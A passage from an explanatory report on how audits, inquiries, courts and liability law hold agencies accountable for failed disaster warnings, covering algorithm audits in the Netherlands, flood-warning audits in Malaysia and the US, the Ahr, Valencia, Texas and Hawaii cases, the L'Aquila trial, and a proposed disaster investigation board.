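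| Days to months | Drought insurance: pay a first part at once and settle the rest later | Taking a child into care: independent review first, except in immediate danger |

Officials have less time to review an alert when the hazard develops quickly, and they should demand more evidence in that time when a false alarm would do more harm. Missile warning is the extreme case, with the least time for review and the most harm from a false alarm.

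With slow hazards, review and action can often happen at the same time. Emily Farr of Oxfam told Devex that the problem is donors who wait for a famine classification before intervening, rather than the classification coming late. If donors release food at Phase 4, the committee can take the time it needs to decide on Phase 5 without leaving people unfed. Malawi's insurer could likewise have paid a small first sum in the spring of 2016 while it investigated the maize. If the model had turned out to be right, the insurer would have paid money it didn't owe, but a policy could allow for this by deducting the sum from later payouts.

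An agency should also decide in advance what happens to an alert while somebody is disputing it. A flood warning should normally stay in force until the officer has checked the complaint, because residents who stay home during a real flood may drown. A school's gun alert should not lead to an armed confrontation until the reviewers agree that it is correct. The famine alert for northern Gaza should also have stayed in force during its review. Keeping a wrong alert would have misdirected some relief planning for a few weeks, but withdrawing a correct one could have delayed food for people who were already starving.

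## Audits, inquiries and court cases

Unlike a challenge, an outside audit can begin without a complaint. State audit offices, which check on parliament's behalf how government spends money, choose many of their own subjects and can demand documents. Inquiries and court cases usually begin only after a warning has failed, and have to rely on whatever evidence survives.

### How state auditors examine algorithms

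The audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom published joint guidance on auditing machine learning in November 2020, according to AI Standards Hub's *Auditing machine learning algorithms* (2020). The *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* from the German office, the Bundesrechnungshof, describes it as the first such guidance agreed between countries. The guidance includes a catalogue of questions that auditors can put to an agency.

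Many of the questions require no knowledge of neural networks. *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*, a summary by Beckstrom, the Norwegian office's chief data scientist, suggests asking whether the agency had a clear goal for the model and whether anyone can maintain it after the consultants leave. On the technical side, auditors should find out whether the developers tested the model on the data they had trained it on, and whether the documentation is good enough for someone else to reproduce the model. They can also train and test other models for comparison, which could show a flood agency whether it needs an opaque model.

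The audit offices differ somewhat on how much expertise auditors need. Beckstrom thinks highly specialised knowledge is not necessarily required, whereas *How to audit artificial intelligence models*, from Britain's National Audit Office (NAO), calls for auditors who understand common programming languages and cloud services. Both can be right, since an auditor needs to read code to retrain a model but not to examine a contract. The NAO also warns that developers tend to optimise a numerical score and neglect other requirements, partly because the officials who will use the model may never have told them about those requirements.

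The Netherlands has gone furthest in applying such guidance. In *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit compared nine algorithms in current use with a list of basic requirements. Three met them all. The auditors favoured algorithms with a large effect on people or a high risk of irresponsible use, so the result does not mean that two-thirds of all Dutch government algorithms would fail.

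The Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine government algorithms and found that three met basic requirements (*Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements*, 2022). One of the three helps decide whether people are medically fit to drive, so an algorithm with serious consequences can meet the requirements. The other two match traffic fines to number plates and check benefit payments. The algorithm most like a warning model was a police system that forecasts where and when incidents are likely. It failed on several counts, and nobody was checking it for bias. Two other organisations had outsourced their algorithms without agreeing who was responsible for what, and one of them could not independently verify that its algorithm judged passport photographs correctly. For six of the nine algorithms, the organisation did not know which staff had access to the algorithm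 and its data.

Most of these are ordinary management failures. An auditor can find them without examining the model's inner workings, and an agency can fix them without making the model easier to explain. But auditors cannot simply recommend switching the algorithm off. When the Dutch social insurance bank stopped using one of its algorithms, staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

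The government's digital minister promised immediate action, but the auditors called the responses of the police and the migration service particularly worrying. Two years later, the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) counted 433 AI systems at 70 organisations. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of these systems, and only 5 per cent (about 22) appeared in the public register. The auditors also noted that organisations have an incentive to classify their systems as low-risk. In February 2026, DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) reported a further case, in the service that assesses whether prisoners are likely to reoffend. The earlier audit of nine systems evidently did not lead the owners of many other systems to follow its example.

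Auditors have also begun to compare countries. The State Comptroller of Israel's *2026 Parallel Audit on AI* (2026) used more than 92 questions to assess several governments' readiness for AI. The results can help a minister write a strategy, but they would not show whether a particular flood model works well.

### Audits of forecasts and warnings

Malaysia's Auditor General tested a flood warning system by comparing its warnings with actual floods. The system covered three river basins, and the published accounts do not describe it as AI. The New Straits Times (2023) reports that 183 areas flooded without a warning bulletin, 306 areas did not match the forecasts, and 28 alerts were wrong about the water level by more than half a metre. Only 32 of 83 warnings met the target of at least two days' notice, according to The Star's *RM145mil national flood warning system a failure* (2023). The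 department replied that some weather develops too fast for that much notice.

The most quoted result was an accuracy of 5.6 per cent. The Public Accounts Committee (2024) of Malaysia's parliament calls this figure "HIT", but it may not be a hit rate in the usual sense. If it is the number of correctly warned areas divided by all the areas that were either warned or flooded, false alarms lower the score as well as misses. The imaginary river model described earlier caught 75 per cent of floods, but on that measure it would score 15 out of 45, or 33 per cent. The Malaysian system did badly however the figure was calculated, but a minister could not directly compare a score on this measure with another system's hit rate.

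The audit also found likely causes. No data arrived from 118 instruments for three months in a row after the 3G phone network closed, and nobody did preventive maintenance at 204 stations. The Public Accounts Committee traced the missing maintenance to a contract without a penalty clause. It also judged the spending unjustified because the predictions were "not 100% accurate", a standard no forecasting system can meet. An agency held to that standard would have good reason not to publish its scores.

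The auditors did not need to understand the forecasting model to do any of this. If the department had used a learned model, the auditors could have made the same comparison and found the same instruments not reporting. They would have had more trouble determining how many of the bad forecasts the missing data had caused, because that requires rerunning the model with the data restored.

In the United States, *Artificial Intelligence in Natural Hazard Modeling* (2023), a report by Congress's auditor, GAO, assesses the technology for storms, hurricanes, floods and wildfires rather than auditing one system. Parts of the report are out of date because few machine-learning models were in routine use then, but its interviews with officials are still relevant. Staff at the Forest Service and the federal emergency agency FEMA said that private companies they had worked with did not give them the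 details of their models, descriptions of the main variables or the sources of the data. Auditors can demand any document an agency holds, but they cannot get these details from an agency that never received them.

State foresters told GAO they were open to using machine learning if it had been proven in real operations, and did not necessarily need to understand how it worked. Forest Service officials, however, said that understanding a model helps users compensate for its flaws. With a traditional fire model, someone who knows the physics can recognise a prediction that contradicts it.

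GAO's *Weather Safety* (2026) examined the National Weather Service's use of AI to translate forecasts and warnings into five languages. About a quarter of the service's forecast offices were taking part in December 2025. An estimated 26 million people in the United States have limited English, so a mistranslated instruction could do a lot of harm. GAO found that the service had set no measurable performance goals for the project. Without them, later auditors will have no definite standard to judge the service against. NOAA, the service's parent agency, agreed to write a better plan, but GAO still listed its recommendation as open.

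In a third audit, *Disaster Risk* (2026), GAO examined FEMA's National Risk Index, which ranks communities by their exposure to 18 hazards. FEMA had not consistently tested how much the results change when developers change a data source or method. The same test applies to learned models and warning systems, though the index is neither. In December 2025, FEMA replaced the data it used to measure social vulnerability. GAO recommended testing such changes and publishing the results, but FEMA's parent department refused, saying it had no further data updates planned. That addresses future changes, but users still lack a full account of how past changes affected their scores.

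Thailand's State Audit Office (2026) has also proposed upgrades to the country's early warning system. Auditors can examine warnings, but so far they have almost never examined a learned forecasting model that officials rely on when they warn the public.

### Four failed warnings

Inquiries have had little occasion to examine AI warning models. *Mapping out AI Functions in Intelligent Disaster (Mis)Management and AI-Caused Disasters* (Pouresmaeil, Afroogh and Jiao, 2025) found no widely publicised disaster that AI had caused, alone or with other factors. The best available evidence therefore comes from inquiries into conventional systems, which show what investigators look for and where they might have difficulty.

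#### The Ahr valley, 2021

On the afternoon of 14 July 2021, the environment agency of the German state of Rhineland-Palatinate forecast that the river Ahr would rise above five metres at Altenahr, where the record was about 3.7 metres. The forecast fell to about four metres in the early evening, then rose to almost seven by 9:30 p.m. The district authority did not tell people near the river to leave until after 11 p.m. The flood killed 136 people in the state, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Ministerium reicht Disziplinarklage gegen Ex-Landrat ein* (2026).

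A committee of the state parliament and the public prosecutors in Koblenz investigated separately. They used the river forecasts, testimony, officials' text messages and police helicopter video of people trapped in flooded houses. The video came to light in autumn 2022, more than a year after the flood, and the state's interior minister resigned soon afterwards.

In April 2024 the prosecutors closed their investigation of Jürgen Pföhler, who had led the district, and one other member of its crisis team. They had found considerable shortcomings in the district's disaster management, but they did not think they could prove that an earlier warning would have saved particular people, which a conviction for negligent homicide would have required.

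Suppose ten people died in one street and a warning two hours earlier would have given each of them a 60 per cent chance of survival. An inquiry can fairly conclude that about six of the deaths were avoidable. A criminal court cannot convict anyone for any of them, because it needs proof that the warning would have saved a particular victim, and for each victim there is a 40 per cent chance that it would have made no difference. That probability would be the same whether a person or a learned model had produced the forecast.

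The parents of Johanna Orth, who died in the Ahr valley flood, tried to force a prosecution. The higher regional court in Koblenz rejected their application, ntv's *Warum wird es nach der Ahrtal-Flut keine Anklage geben?* (2026) reported in June. Their lawyer was prepared to go to the Federal Constitutional Court, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Opferanwalt Hecken ist bereit zum Gang nach Karlsruhe* (2026).

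Disciplinary law offers another route, since it concerns whether an official neglected a duty. Rhein-Zeitung's *Disziplinarverfahren gegen Pföhler in neuem Ministerium* (2026) reports that the state opened such a case against Pföhler in August 2021 but suspended it during the criminal investigation, and that his pension was cut in the meantime. At the start of December 2026, the responsible ministry asked the administrative court in Trier to remove his pension entirely. Rhein-Zeitung's *Gericht* (2026) reported on 3 December that the court had not yet set a hearing date. More than five years after the flood, no court has decided whether he breached his duties.

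#### Valencia, 2024

Spain's state weather agency issued a red warning for the Valencia region before 8 a.m. on 29 October 2024. That afternoon, the river basin authority emailed the regional emergency centre measurements from the Poyo ravine, which runs through the suburbs south of the city. At 4:13 p.m. the flow was about 28 cubic metres a second and falling. The next email about the ravine, at 6:43 p.m., gave a flow of almost 1,700. The regional government sent an alert to phones at 8:11 p.m., 88 minutes after that email, when water had already filled many streets. About 230 people died in the province.

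An investigating judge in the suburb of Catarroja collected emergency calls, phone records, messages and recordings from the crisis meeting. The judge concluded that the alert was late and wrongly worded, and that the deaths could have been avoided. In March 2025 the judge named the region's former interior minister and a former deputy as suspects. The regional president, whose whereabouts that afternoon had become a scandal, announced his resignation in November. The criminal case was still at the investigation stage at the end of 2025.

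Much of the dispute is about the two and a half hours between the emails. The regional government complained of an information blackout, while its critics replied that emergency calls were coming in and officials could have checked the gauge data themselves. A judge can weigh these claims because a flow in cubic metres per second means the same thing to everyone. If a learned model had combined the gauge readings, rainfall and calls into a single risk score, the judge would also have to ask what the score was at 5:30 p.m., who could see it and whether they had reason to trust it.

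#### Texas Hill Country, 2025

The National Weather Service issued a flood watch for the Texas Hill Country on the afternoon of 3 July 2025. At 1:14 a.m. on 4 July it sent a flash flood warning for Kerr County to mobile phones, and at 4:03 a.m. it raised this to a flash flood emergency, its most serious grade. At 4:22 a.m. a firefighter asked the county's dispatchers to send residents an alert through the local system. The dispatcher said a supervisor would have to approve it, and some residents received nothing from the county for over an hour. The floods killed more than 130 people across Texas, including 27 campers and counsellors at Camp Mystic, a girls' summer camp beside the Guadalupe River.

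The times of the federal warnings were public from the start, and journalists obtained the dispatch recording. State legislators held a hearing in the county seat at the end of July, where the county's emergency coordinator testified to having been ill and asleep during the first hours of the flood. The state passed laws on camp safety and flood sirens that September. In November 2025, families of the Camp Mystic victims sued the camp and its owners, so a central question in court is how a private business responded to a government warning.

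In this case, the forecast seems to have been stronger than its delivery. If a learned model had raised the warning level by itself, investigators might have been less certain why the emergency came at 4:03 and not, say, at 3:00. Investigators can ask forecasters which radar image or report persuaded them, but with such a model they would have only a probability that had crossed a threshold.

#### Hawaii, 2018

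At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile. The state sent a correction 38 minutes later. In April the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telecoms, reported that a supervisor had started an unannounced drill by phone, using a script that contained both the word "exercise" and the sentence "This is not a drill". The officer who sent the alert later claimed to have heard "This is not a drill" but not "exercise". The software's confirmation prompt did not make clear that the alert was live.

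Hawaii officials knew within minutes that the missile alert of January 2018 was false. They had no message ready for retracting it, and spent much of the 38 minutes before the correction working out how to send one. The state dismissed the officer who sent the alert, and the head of its emergency agency resigned. The Federal Communications Commission recommended that two people approve any live alert and that test and live systems be kept apart, as NORAD had learned to do in 1979.

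The officer declined to be interviewed by the commission, which had to rely on a written statement the officer had given the state. People's decisions can therefore be opaque too, and people, unlike models, may have a motive to withhold their reasons. Investigators still pieced together a convincing explanation from the script, the software and the other witnesses.

#### Where an opaque model would leave a gap

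| Warning | Evidence that settled most questions | Question a learned model could leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Ahr valley | Forecasts, text messages, helicopter video | Should staff have trusted the lower forecast that evening? |
| Valencia | Timed emails, emergency calls, phone records | What danger did the officials' screen show between the emails? |
| Texas | Timed warnings, dispatch recording, testimony | Why did the grade rise at 4:03 and not earlier? |
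| Hawaii | Drill script, software, written statement | Almost none, because no forecast was involved |

The gaps are narrower than one might expect. A record of times and messages is enough to show that, in all four cases, people had information that called for action or a retraction well before the public heard from them. A replay would also answer part of each question in the last column. For example, an expert could run a learned river model on the afternoon's rain forecast and then on the evening's to see whether the newer forecast had caused the dip on the Ahr.

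A replay cannot supply a reason that the staff could have weighed at the time. If an official knows that the river forecast fell because one rain forecast moved the storm 20 kilometres, they can decide to distrust it and keep the alarm in place. Officials who see only a lower number have less basis for doubting it, so it is harder to blame them for believing it.

### The L'Aquila trial

Italy did not prosecute seismologists in the L'Aquila case for failing to predict an earthquake, although scientists often describe it that way. In early 2009, months of small tremors had alarmed people in the city, and on 31 March Italy's Major Risks Commission met there to discuss them. Shortly before the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of the national civil protection department, told a television interviewer that the tremors were a favourable sign because they were discharging energy.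 Seismologists do not accept this. He also agreed with the interviewer's suggestion that people should relax with a glass of wine. Six days later, an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 killed more than 300 people.

Prosecutors argued that the commission had assessed the risk superficially and reassured the public. Relatives testified that some victims had usually spent the night outdoors after a strong tremor, but stayed inside on the night of the earthquake because of what officials had said. The prosecution also had a recorded phone call in which the head of civil protection described the meeting as a media operation meant to calm people. In October 2012 the court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison.

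In November 2014 the appeal court acquitted all six scientists because it did not hold them responsible for the reassurance, and it reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. Italy's highest court upheld both decisions a year later.

This suggests that an agency using learned models may face more legal risk from an unjustified all-clear than from a missed event, and software can give an all-clear without anyone intending it. A map that colours a valley green, or a chatbot that tells a resident there is no flood risk tonight, may change what people do just as the interview did. A 4 per cent forecast should reach the public as a small chance of flooding, and somebody should be responsible for checking that it does.

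The case is a limited precedent because it arose under Italian criminal law and because proving that a statement caused a death depended on unusually specific testimony about what families did before and after hearing it.

### Who is liable when a model errs

It is hard to sue the American government over a warning. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows claims for negligence by federal employees, but excludes decisions that involve discretion, meaning a choice based on policy. Courts apply a two-step test that the Supreme Court set out in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988). They first ask whether the official had a choice, since nobody has discretion to break a specific mandatory rule. If so, they ask whether it was the kind of choice that involves weighing social, economic or political considerations.

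*Brown v. United States* (1986) applied the exclusion to a weather forecast. In 1980, lobster fishermen died in a storm off New England that the National Weather Service had not predicted. Their families argued that the service was negligent in not repairing a broken weather buoy and not telling fishermen that the buoy's data were missing. A trial court awarded damages, but the appeal court reversed the decision, holding that how much to spend on buoys and how reliable to make them were policy choices that courts should not second-guess.

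The US government has had additional protection from claims over floods since 1928, when Congress excluded federal liability for flood damage in a flood control law. In *National Manufacturing Co. v. United States* (1954), businesses flooded in Kansas City in 1951 claimed that the government's river forecasts had misled them. They lost, partly because of that law.

By the same reasoning, the decision to buy a learned model, or to accept its false alarm ratio, would probably count as policy. A fixed rule could weaken the protection. If an agency required staff to issue a warning whenever the model's probability passed 50 per cent, staff who ignored a 62 per cent forecast would have had no discretion to exercise. A cautious legal department therefore has a reason to prefer vague instructions, which are the hardest to audit.

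Immunity is reasonable because an agency that had to pay for missed floods but not for false alarms would issue many more false alarms to protect its own budget. Suppose it owed 20 million in compensation for each miss. In the earlier example of a town with 20 million at stake, this would double the cost of a miss and halve the warning threshold from 5 to 2.5 per cent. Immunity covers only damages, so Congress can still ask questions, an agency can still dismiss someone and an auditor can still publish a poor score.

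The supplier's legal position is less settled. In a hypothetical case, the company behind Sallowford's model releases an update that lowers the forecast chance of flooding on the night from 62 to 40 per cent. No alert goes out and the town floods. The officer saw nothing that called for an alert. The agency had tested the previous version and relied on the company to test the new one. The company points to a contract that describes its forecasts as guidance and leaves every decision to the agency. Each has a fair argument, so the residents may have nobody to sue.

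American law could also protect the company. Under *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a contractor can escape liability for a design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. The case concerned a helicopter door. The defence suits a learned model less well, because an agency can specify the model's inputs and minimum scores in advance, but not how it should behave in every storm.

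The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive is more favourable to victims. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. A court can order a company to disclose evidence. It can also presume that a product was defective if the company refuses, or if the claimant shows that a defect is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively hard to prove. These rules address opacity quite directly, because a claimant can win even when nobody can explain the company's model.

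Two exclusions in the directive could affect liability for warnings. The directive does not treat information as a product, so a company that supplies finished forecasts but keeps the model to itself may argue that it sold only information. It also exempts free software supplied outside any commercial activity. An agency that runs an openly licensed model supplied this way would have nobody to share the liability with, but that seems a reasonable trade-off for full control of the weights.

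The simplest way to close the accountability gap is for the agency to remain answerable to the public in every case and recover money from the supplier by contract. Residents could then complain without first finding out who made the error. The agency would also have a strong motive to keep the old version of the model, test the new one and record which was running, because it could not recover anything without that evidence.

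### A standing body for disaster investigations

Legislators, prosecutors, a judge or the agency itself may investigate a failed warning, and many of them have never examined a disaster before. Air crashes have dedicated investigators, who start work within hours and whose only task is to prevent the next crash. The American meteorologist Mike Smith has argued for years for a disaster review board modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes. In 2020, Senators Brian Schatz and Bill Cassidy proposed a bill to create a National Disaster Safety Board, but Congress did not pass it.

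Such a body would need stronger powers over models than a typical inquiry has. It should be able to order an agency and its supplier to preserve the weights, inputs, seeds and logs on the day of the disaster, before an update or routine deletion removes them. Its own staff should also have the right to run the model and change the inputs. If Google's earthquake alerts had come under a body like this, the public might not have waited almost two and a half years for the figures on Türkiye. Air investigators can reconstruct a flight largely because the law requires airliners to carry recorders. Warning agencies would need an equivalent duty to keep records, or the files a disaster board requests might not exist.

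Protection for testimony is the other feature worth copying. International aviation rules define the purpose of an investigation as preventing accidents, not assigning blame, and restrict the use of witness statements for other purposes. American law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about a crash out of lawsuits for damages, though lawyers can use the facts its investigators collect. Under rules like these, an officer who approved a bad alert in a hurry is more likely to admit it, which would help investigators find out whether the warning desk was understaffed.

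Victims' families may reasonably feel that keeping an investigation's evidence out of court shields the people who failed them. In the Ahr valley, relatives have spent years trying to get the evidence before a court. The usual compromise protects what people tell investigators but leaves logs, forecasts and messages open to everyone. This works better for learned models than for most subjects, because investigators can trace a model's part in a decision from files, without relying on testimony.

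The transportation board has about 400 staff and cost about $140 million in 2024. A unit that examined only warnings could be far smaller. With 25 investigators at an assumed $250,000 each, including overheads, it would cost a little over $6 million a year. In the earlier example of a town on an imaginary river, correctly warning of one more flood saves 19 million after the cost of protection. The unit would pay for itself if its recommendations led to one more successful warning every three years.

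A more serious objection is that disasters differ from air crashes. Thousands of aircraft share a design, so finding a fault in one helps protect the rest, but the Ahr valley's geography and the habits of its district office are specific to that place. Flood deaths also depend on where a council allowed people to build, and a technical board would find it hard to judge such decisions without entering politics. Learned models partly weaken this objection, because if 80 countries use forecasts from the same flood model, a defect found on one river may well affect others.

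A disaster board's independence would be hard to secure. The transportation board invites manufacturers to take part in its investigations because they know their aircraft best, and critics have long worried about the influence this gives them. A disaster board would depend on AI companies in the same way unless it could hire people able to test a model without the companies' help. It could only recommend changes, and the Dutch experience with algorithm audits suggests that some agencies would ignore its recommendations.

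The Dutch Safety Board already investigates accidents and disasters in many sectors, under a law that limits the use of its witness statements in court. Sweden and Finland have bodies with similarly wide remits. Adding a few people who can rerun a past forecast to such a body would be cheaper and quicker than founding a new one. Its remit should include false alarms and near misses, which are far more common than catastrophes. More witnesses survive these events, and prosecutors have less reason to take the files before investigators do.
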